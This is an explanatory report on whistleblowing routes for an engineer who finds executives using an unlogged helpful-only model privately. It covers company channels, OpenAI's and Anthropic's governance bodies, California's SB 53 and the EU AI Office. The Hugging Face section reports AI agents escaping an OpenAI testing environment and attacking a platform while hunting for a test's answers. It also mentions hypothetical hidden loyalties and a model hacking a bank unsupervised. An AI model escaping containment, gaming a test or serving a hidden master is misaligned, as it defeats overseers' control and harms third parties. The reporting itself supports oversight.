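If the engineer's company has a channel like OpenAI's and she reports misconduct on a Monday, she should have an acknowledgement by Wednesday. Her report names all three executives and describes the copy, the accounts and the missing logs. Compliance could understand her claim by consulting in-house AI experts, as long as it doesn't choose one of the deputies or someone who works for them. It would then need the access list and the history of the logging setting. If it asks the infrastructure team for them, the executives may hear about it that day.

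Compliance staff can investigate, but they probably can't suspend the chief executive's account against his wishes. They need the board for that. Under a policy like OpenAI's, they may notify the board's Audit Committee but do not have to. SB 53 would not require the company to tell the other directors until the end of the quarter. The engineer could wait 30 days for her first progress report, nearly as long as the executives had already been using the copy when she found it.

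AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before they raise a high-stakes concern internally. It cites research that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure may overstate the danger of internal reporting, because most whistleblowers start inside the company. Three-quarters of those who won awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first reported internally. The advice is still sound for an employee accusing the chief executive. AIWI also runs a service called Third Opinion, through which the employee could anonymously ask outside experts, without revealing confidential information, whether there is a good reason to run a helpful-only model without logs.

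Anonymity could also hurt her in court. If the company fires her and she sues under SB 53, she must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company could answer that it never knew who sent the report. If she succeeds, the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. She should therefore keep any case number or receipt the channel gives her, and ask her lawyer whether and when to put her name to the complaint.

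## The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

If a company's directors are too close to the chief executive to act on a warning, an employee could take it to whoever appoints them. At most companies, shareholders appoint the directors. At OpenAI, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation does, and at Anthropic, the five-seat Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Each body can replace directors who supervise the chief executive, though neither runs its company.

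### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

In October 2025 OpenAI completed what it called a recapitalisation. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. The nonprofit that controls it took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. The foundation also kept the right to appoint every director of the company and remove any of them at any time.

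However, using that right against the company's board would require most of the Foundation's directors to act against themselves. When the deal closed, all but one of them also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would have no seat on the company's board, though two would still be a small minority of the Foundation's directors.

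Kolter's committee has more specific powers. It may review how the company develops and deploys models, require safeguards, and halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same safety information as its directors. Days after the deal closed, he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

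The power to halt releases would not apply to a copy of a model that three executives use in private, because that is not a release. The power to require safeguards might apply, since the committee could require the company to log every use of a helpful-only model. The company's lawyers could object that the committee's remit covers only developing and deploying models, not executives' private use. That objection is weak, but arguing about it would take time.

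### Why a charity has an outside supervisor

A charity has no owners who could sue when its directors misuse its assets. Its donors have given their money away, and the public it serves is too large and vague a group to bring a case. American states therefore make their attorney general the guardian of charitable property. In California, the Attorney General can demand a charity's records, sue to recover misused assets and ask a court to remove directors. An outsider usually needs the Attorney General's permission to bring such a case. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states oversee it.

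The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a good deal of leverage over the restructuring. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and the company dropped it in May 2025 after talks with both offices. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation by the California office, which secured promises that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, give priority to safety and stay in California. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, obtained the conditions about Kolter's committee and the overlapping boards, as well as a rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. OpenAI must tell her office in advance about significant changes to its governance.

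An attorney general is more independent than anyone inside OpenAI because the chief executive cannot dismiss them. Charity law may also help an employee who reports misuse where laws written for AI do not. Executives who divert OpenAI's most valuable model for their own purposes are arguably harming the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company and owns a quarter of it. This argument is untested, and the attorney general supervises the Foundation more directly than the company. The attorney general's staff would also have to find their own technical experts.

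A year and a half is a reasonable time to negotiate a restructuring, but the engineer has only days to act. One of the folders she found also has the surname of an official whose agency oversees the company. If that official works for the attorney general, the engineer would have to consider who in that office would open her letter.

### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic has no parent charity. It became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) and had to describe its governance to investors beforehand. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, set out five classes of shares.

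| Class | Holder | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | 49.9% on general matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

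The trust fills four of the seven board seats. The founders' share, which carries 50.1% of the votes, controls the election of the other directors and almost everything else that shareholders decide. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use these votes, they are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A chief executive who is also a founder therefore does not control the founders' votes alone, and his co-founders could use them against him.

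The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, and Anthropic says they have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors. In October 2026 the chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty.

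The trust does not fully control one of its four board seats, that of the "designated" director. If the trust wants to appoint that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to make nominations, but it exempts companies that a single body controls. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported. She is the chief executive's sister, so if he were the one accused, a close relative could help to delay the trust's appointment of the designated director.

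### Who can change the trust

The trust's power has no expiry date, but under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without its trustees' consent. Anthropic did not publish the thresholds then, and critics objected that outsiders could not tell whether the trust would survive a serious dispute with investors.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer, examined the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the October filing. The certificate allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several shareholder classes agreed. From this, the writer inferred that any means of overriding the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German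 version of a Wall Street Journal report, also described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI is an uncomfortable precedent, because Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, while OpenAI's had only a letter.

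An attorney general would probably not help the trustees in such a dispute. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust is a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve an aim and not to benefit particular people. The 2023 design let the company and some large, long-standing shareholders enforce the trust's terms. This group is much narrower than the Foundation's supervisors, and it includes the company the trust is meant to restrain.

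### Removing a chief executive, step by step

The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company expressly denied them any authority over daily management or strategy. Dismissal requires a board majority, so the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected or replace them.

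In April 2026 Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of its board. A month later one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned, and in late October his seat was still empty. That left three trust-appointed directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Because a tied motion fails, the trust-appointed directors could have passed a motion that the Amodeis opposed only if Razavi voted with them, Dario Amodei withdrew from the meeting, or the trust filled the fourth seat first. If that seat belongs to the designated director, filling it could require a vote among thousands of employees, which would make it hard to keep an accusation confidential.

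Delaware's rules on consent and notice can make it hard to remove a chief executive who sits on the board. A board can usually act without meeting only if every director signs, and a chief executive is unlikely to sign his own dismissal. Directors who call a special meeting normally have to notify all their colleagues, including him. A regular meeting is easier because directors generally have no right to advance notice of what it will discuss. Delaware's Supreme Court held this in *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), where a founder's fellow directors had planned his removal as chief executive without telling him and carried it out at a scheduled meeting. But the engineer may not be able to wait for the next regular meeting.

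A founder removed as chief executive could also keep his board seat and vote if most of his co-founders still supported him, because the trust has no power over the seats that the founders' share fills. To get the job back, he would need the support of at least one of the trust's directors.

OpenAI's formal steps are simpler. A majority of the company's board can dismiss the chief executive. If that board refuses, the Foundation's board can replace the company's directors with new ones who could. But this would be a weak form of appeal, because nearly the same people, including Altman, sit on both boards.

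All of this assumes that somebody has told the trustees or the Foundation about the misuse. Anthropic's trust is entitled to advance notice of certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops supposes that this is meant to let the trust intervene through its directors. But three executives using a model on the company's own computers would not be transferring it, and they would be unlikely to put the matter on an agenda, so the trustees would know only what the engineer told them.

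### Direct access, advisers and past decisions

Neither company has published a way for an employee to take an accusation against the chief executive directly to the body above the board. At OpenAI, the board members who can receive reports might include Foundation directors, because the two boards share members. The Foundation's safety committee has received a letter from the three researchers dismissed in October 2026, but only after their dismissal.

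When Anthropic published its policy, the two executives who could receive reports were Jared Kaplan and Daniela Amodei. Both are co-founders and part-owners of the company that holds the 50.1% vote. The trustees' names are public, so an employee could write to one, but she would have no promise of confidentiality or a reply.

Staffing is another weakness of both bodies. Jennings's conditions give the Foundation access to OpenAI's models and to support from the company's employees. This helps with charitable work but is of little use for investigating those employees' bosses. Kolter can judge technical evidence, but he would still need someone outside the company to collect it. Anthropic's trust has not announced any technical staff. One proposal from outside the company is for the trust to hire an expert who owns no Anthropic equity and whom Anthropic cannot dismiss. In October, *Anthropic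 adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the appointment of Stubbs, who already advises the government on national security. He could follow an explanation of access records, but he may not know where a cloud system keeps them.

No public record shows the Foundation or the trust overruling management since acquiring their present powers. Executives may have avoided decisions the trustees or the committee would oppose, objections may have stayed private, or nobody may have seriously objected. Because Kolter has been silent about his committee, all of these remain possible.

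### Are these bodies too weak or too strong?

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership largely supports that description. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. The obvious complaint about OpenAI is that the boards of the company and the Foundation overlap, because a director who has just approved something at the company's meeting is unlikely to condemn it at the Foundation's.

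Other critics think such bodies have too much power. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's old structure with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board after the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion in a dispute over one of that board's political decisions. A critic told the magazine that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever could not easily remove them. An employee accusing a chief executive might want an overseer with that independence. But the value of an overseer whom nobody can remove depends on its judgement, and a mistaken one could wreck a company over a confidential test.

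Anthropic replies that its structure protects the mission from investors, and that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of that mission. It says the provisions for ending or changing the special shares preserve flexibility if circumstances change. OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in control, and now has a large fortune and two attorneys general watching. Both replies are fair, but they mostly concern pressure from shareholders, which is a different danger from leadership misuse. A founder's voting power protects the company from impatient investors even if the founder is dishonest.

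### Companies with a controlling founder and no such body

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and he holds most of the shareholder votes because his special shares carry ten votes each. Directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Since early 2026, xAI has belonged to SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs and controls. Neither company has a charity or trust that picks any of its directors.

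An outside director at one of these companies could still help the engineer by having the records copied and passing them to the authorities before the founder had the director replaced. But a director who confronted the founder first would probably lose both the board seat and the evidence, so the director would have to take the warning outside the company almost at once.

### Where the engineer could send her warning

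If the engineer worked at OpenAI, she should write to Kolter personally rather than to the Foundation's board, because the board includes the chief executive she suspects. Kolter could ask for a list of every internal model running without safeguards or logs, and the accounts with access to each. His committee reviews security, so he could ask for this without revealing that anyone has complained. He should have an outside examiner collect the information directly from the computers. If the copy turned up, his committee could demand that the company restore logging and restrict access. Suspending the chief executive would still require a majority vote of a board, and Kolter has one vote on the Foundation's board and none on the company's board.

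At Anthropic she could write to a trustee, who does not depend on the executives for salary or shares. The trustee could not order anyone to preserve files, but the three trust-elected directors could press for it, and Liddell and Narasimhan already make up the board's safety and risk committee. The directors should at least pay attention to a call from the trustees, who can remove them. The trustee would have to insist that the directors hire their own examiner before questioning management, because a busy director's natural first step is to call the president and ask whether the warning has merit.

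## California's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services

A state attorney general can demand a company's records and take it to court, while trustees and foundation directors have to work through the company they oversee. California's Attorney General matters most to frontier developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their staff are in the state and because he enforces SB 53. The Attorney General is elected and heads the state's Department of Justice. Rob Bonta has held the office since 2021. SB 53 also gave a role to the Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with earthquakes, floods and wildfires.

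### What each office receives and can do

California law requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. They also include a model deceiving its own developer, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

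Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only the reports companies send. The engineer has no incident to report, because she knows of no death or injury and, as far as she can tell, a person, not the model, switched off the logging.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. As with the internal channel, she must have reasonable cause to believe that her warning reveals a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules. The law does not list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient, so it might not protect an employee who told that office about a dangerous but lawful practice.

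Either office may pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, each office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. The Office of Emergency Services will report on incidents and the Attorney General on employees' warnings. Until the Attorney General's first report appears, outsiders can't easily tell how many employees have used the route.

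LawAI found that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties when a large developer breaks its own frontier AI framework, makes certain false statements, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. Each penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. Large developers earn more than $500 million a year, so the maximum is less than a day's revenue. The legislature did not say how to count violations, so five weeks of unlogged use might count as one violation or dozens.

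LawAI adds that if nobody has broken a law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, even if a covered employee was entitled to warn him. The engineer therefore needs to know whether her report describes a danger, a violation of the law, or both.

### Applying the definition of catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable and material. It must also meet the first two conditions in the table and at least one of the last three.

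| Condition in SB 53 | The engineer's case |
|---|---|
| The risk comes from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model | Probably met, since the company stores the copy even if the executives use it for themselves |
| The model would materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Not met on what she has seen |
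| The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | No sign of this |
| The model carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Possible extortion, but the executives seem to be directing it |
| The model evades the control of its developer or user | No sign of this, since it seems to do what its users ask |

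LawAI reads the human oversight condition as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs a model to commit, regardless of scale. The legislators were mainly worried about weapons and about systems that escape control.

The engineer's lawyer could argue for a narrower reading of "oversight". An executive might ask the model what the official owes, and the model might break into a bank's computers to find out. The executive chose the aim but may not have known about the break-in, let alone supervised it. A judge who interpreted the act liberally might accept that nobody meaningfully oversaw the attack. But the engineer would still have to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and lost share value doesn't count, so the argument is unlikely to help her.

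A hidden loyalty might fit the definition better. A model that secretly served the chief executive would arguably be evading its developer's control, because the developer is the company, not the person who runs it. But the engineer has no evidence of a hidden loyalty, and the casualty and damage thresholds would also apply.

SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". The executives might say that the private copy served a secret government contract, and the engineer could not check this. But gathering material to blackmail a senator would not be lawful, so the exclusion would not cover it. Even where the exclusion applies, it only limits what counts as a catastrophic risk, and the company's other duties remain. Under a separate clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, so the Attorney General would need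 to see the contract before accepting the executives' explanation.

An employee who could show a catastrophic risk would also need to be a covered employee, and it is unclear how many people are. LawAI thinks the term could include much of a company's staff or only part of its safety team. The argument for the broader reading is that the whistleblower provisions define critical safety incidents to include unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes loss of property, and anyone who helps keep the weights secure is in some sense responsible for managing that risk. The engineer maintains the computers that hold the weights, so she has a reasonable claim to be covered, but no court has settled the question. If she were a contractor, she would probably not be protected at all.

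### Reporting a breach of law instead

The engineer does not have to show a catastrophe if she reasonably believes that someone broke a law. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the general whistleblower statute, protects any employee who reports such a violation to a government or law enforcement agency. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for those who are not "covered employees", and it forbids frontier developers to sign contracts that stop covered employees from using it. Her uncertain status as a covered employee therefore matters much less if she reports lawbreaking.

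She could start with her company's frontier AI framework, which she can read without taking anything confidential. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders as well as outsiders. It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use and the internal governance that makes staff follow the rules. The private copy may breach both a promise to log internal use and a rule that two people must approve every new copy of an unreleased model. The company might reply that the chief executive approved the copy, which would be hard to rebut if the framework is vague.

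She could also report a false statement. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. Suppose the company announced last month that it monitors all internal use of its strongest model, but the engineer knows of five weeks when it didn't. SB 53 excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time, and the employee who wrote the announcement may not have known about the copy. The Attorney General would then have to argue that the chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's.

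Blackmail and bribery would be more serious, and section 1102.5 covers reports of either, but her evidence for them is thinner. A sensible report would present the missing logs as a probable breach of the framework and the folders as grounds for suspecting a crime. If the suspicion proved wrong, she could still cite the probable breach as a reason for going to the authorities.

### Companies whose models fall below 10^26 operations

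SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good answers. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). The threshold had seemed a reasonable way to pick out the most capable models when the legislature passed the act.

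backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added that many of the models had used considerably less and that the figure included reinforcement learning. In a reply, another user, Vladimir Nesov, noted that the statement left room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. It would not bring the smaller models under all of SB 53's rules, however, because the law requires a framework only for models above the threshold. If the executives' private copy were one of the smaller models, the engineer could lose her best argument.

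The whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk by reference to any "foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore warn the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk from a model that needed far less computing power than a frontier model requires. Section 1102.5 has no computing threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

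### The attack on Hugging Face

The first large test of California's powers came in 2026 and involved an accident. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. Agents are systems that use a model and other software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 of the escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They accessed five customer datasets.

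OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. It said it had not noticed that it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation at the beginning of September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, covered the investigation by 6 September and quoted him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". On 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the office served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced this the next day. The lawsuit followed on 16 November, almost seven weeks after the subpoena.

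The attack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, although one might expect the law to cover such an event. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The best argument for counting it is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, which showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That argument would depend on records that OpenAI holds.

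### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both OpenAI's company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. Its caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares, such as the safety of a river or a road. Both laws are older than SB 53, which the caption does not cite. Bonta is treating OpenAI's experiments as a hazard to everyone who uses a computer connected to the internet.

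These laws have an advantage over SB 53 because they allow a court to order a company to stop, while SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The $2,500 penalty is a tiny fraction of SB 53's maximum fine, so the orders and the surrender of profits matter more to the case than the penalties.

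The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. One of these was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published plan for managing severe risks, which called for continuous monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. If Bonta can prove that OpenAI failed to follow the framework, an employee elsewhere who reports a broken promise about monitoring would have a useful precedent, even though the case rests on other laws.

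Much of the dispute is about information. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It alleges that OpenAI had responded to the state's subpoenas with only a little public information, some "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Months after it began looking into the attack, the state was still complaining that it could not see what had happened inside the company, despite its power to subpoena records.

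OpenAI disputes this picture. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports its spokesman Drew Pusateri's response that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The court has not ruled on the dispute. OpenAI did disclose the attack itself, and *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that it notified 100 outside organisations affected by its models' behaviour. But neither fact shows that OpenAI gave the state the internal records the state requested.

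The complaint's introduction makes little use of what employees have said. It quotes a statement by current and former OpenAI staff about the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" to show that the danger is urgent. Its facts about the July attack come largely from what OpenAI and Hugging Face had already said. The engineer would instead be offering the state a fact that no victim has noticed and the company has not admitted.

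Helping outside investigators informally is riskier than writing to the Attorney General, because SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include independent evaluators, even those the employer has invited in. According to Duball, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had been the company's contact for the outside organisations reviewing the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

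### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee them, and the state's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department has more experience of inspecting secretive companies than an emergency agency does, but the new office has no record yet. The act has no whistleblower protections, so an employee would rely on New York's general law. LawAI notes that this law is broader than California's because it protects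 contractors and covers some dangers that break no law. An engineer in New York would therefore have better legal protection when warning about a danger, though blackmail may not count as a threat to public health or safety under that law.

### Could Congress take these powers away?

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption, and SB 53, by its own terms, gives way to federal law where the two conflict. Two drafts in 2026 would have used that power, but neither had become law by early December. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on a Senate draft that would override state AI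 laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to remain after the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, though she thinks a federal standard is now possible.

California's powers remain in force for now. SB 53 is the most at risk, because a federal AI bill would probably target it directly. The Unfair Competition Law and section 1102.5 apply to every kind of business and would be harder to override, although a broadly worded bill could still limit their use against AI companies. The Senate draft might help an employee like the engineer if it created a federal office that could act on her warning. If Congress suspended the state rules without replacing them, she would lose the legal force behind her company's framework.

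### The engineer goes to the Attorney General

The engineer should report to the Attorney General rather than the Office of Emergency Services, preferably through a lawyer. Any employee can call his office's whistleblower hotline, but LawAI notes that staff are supposed to refer calls to the appropriate government authority. If they sent her report to the agency that oversees the company, the official named on one of her folders might hear of it and contact the executives. Her lawyer should name the official at the start and ask the office not to refer the report to that agency.

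A lawyer could instead contact the deputies who are suing OpenAI. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and they have had reason to learn how a frontier developer tests its models, what its safeguards are and which records it keeps. They would be less likely than most officials to think that the existence of a helpful-only model is itself the misconduct. They may still need an outside engineer to tell them where the access records are and how quickly somebody could erase them. LawAI urged both California offices to acquire that kind of expertise.

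The deputies would then have to choose how to ask for the evidence. A subpoena would go to the company, whose lawyers would probably tell the chief executive the same day. Destroying records after that could be a crime, but three people already blackmailing officials might take the risk. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face subpoena, as the state describes it, also suggests that a company can hand over very little for weeks.

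Because blackmail and bribery are crimes, Bonta's department can also have its own investigators ask a judge for a warrant to search the company without notice. A crash report and two surnames might not be enough to persuade the judge. Sworn statements from the engineer and from the colleague who can confirm the private copy would strengthen the request. The engineer should be ready to sign hers before her lawyer makes the first call.

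## The European AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The office already has specialists in testing these models, while California's lawyers might have to hire someone who can read a frontier developer's access records. Since November 2025 the office has also run a whistleblower tool for people who work in AI. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) called the tool the first of its kind in the world, but AIWI was not a neutral judge because it had given some advice on the tool's policies.

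### The whistleblower tool

Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the tool. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, so a director could use it too. They can report possible breaches of the AI Act and other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. An employee doesn't have to show a risk of mass casualties, which she might have to do under SB 53.

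Each whistleblower gets a secure inbox. According to the European Commission, she can use it to follow her report's progress and answer officials' questions while remaining anonymous. She can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The inbox partly solves the engineer's problem with her company's own channel, where a report detailed enough to prompt action might also expose her. She could first describe an unlogged internal copy of a model, and give the two surnames only after officials had told her how they would use them.

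Three staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally to give feedback within three months.

Documents she attaches could still reach the company's side if the Commission opens proceedings to fine the company. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, people who volunteer documents agree that the company may get access to them. Access is possible only after the Commission has sent the company its preliminary findings. A few named outside lawyers and experts can then read the file, but they may not pass its contents on. The company itself receives the documents that the findings mention, with the confidential parts removed. The engineer should therefore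 say in her first message which details would identify her.

The Commission also opened two complaint channels in 2026, but neither suits the employee. The general complaint tool covers AI systems, meaning finished products. The Commission excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties, from this tool. The second channel lets companies that build products on another company's model complain about such breaches by email, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Both channels require the complainant's name.

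### Protection for employees in Europe and America

The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. It has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Before then, most reporters had to rely on the office's promise of confidentiality. Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, but they remain protected even if nobody broke the law. But *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, notes that the Directive protects employees whose contracts fall under EU law.

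An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but the Directive won't protect her, and California law may not either. SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among its protected recipients, and Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of federal, state or local law, not European law. AIWI suggests that she might qualify for the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower protections if her information shows that the company misled shareholders. If the colleague who can confirm the private copy works in Dublin under an Irish contract, he could file the report with much less risk.

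She could also point to a promise her employer may have made. Model providers can sign a Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter, while Meta declined to sign the code. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives authorities work-related information about systemic risks from their models, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The promise is not limited to staff in Europe. She probably couldn't sue her employer for breaking it, though, because the company made the promise to the Commission and not to her.

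### What the Commission can demand

Model providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's four main powers over models as steps of increasing severity, backed by fines.

| Article | Power | Possible use in the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask which internal models run without logs, and who can use them |
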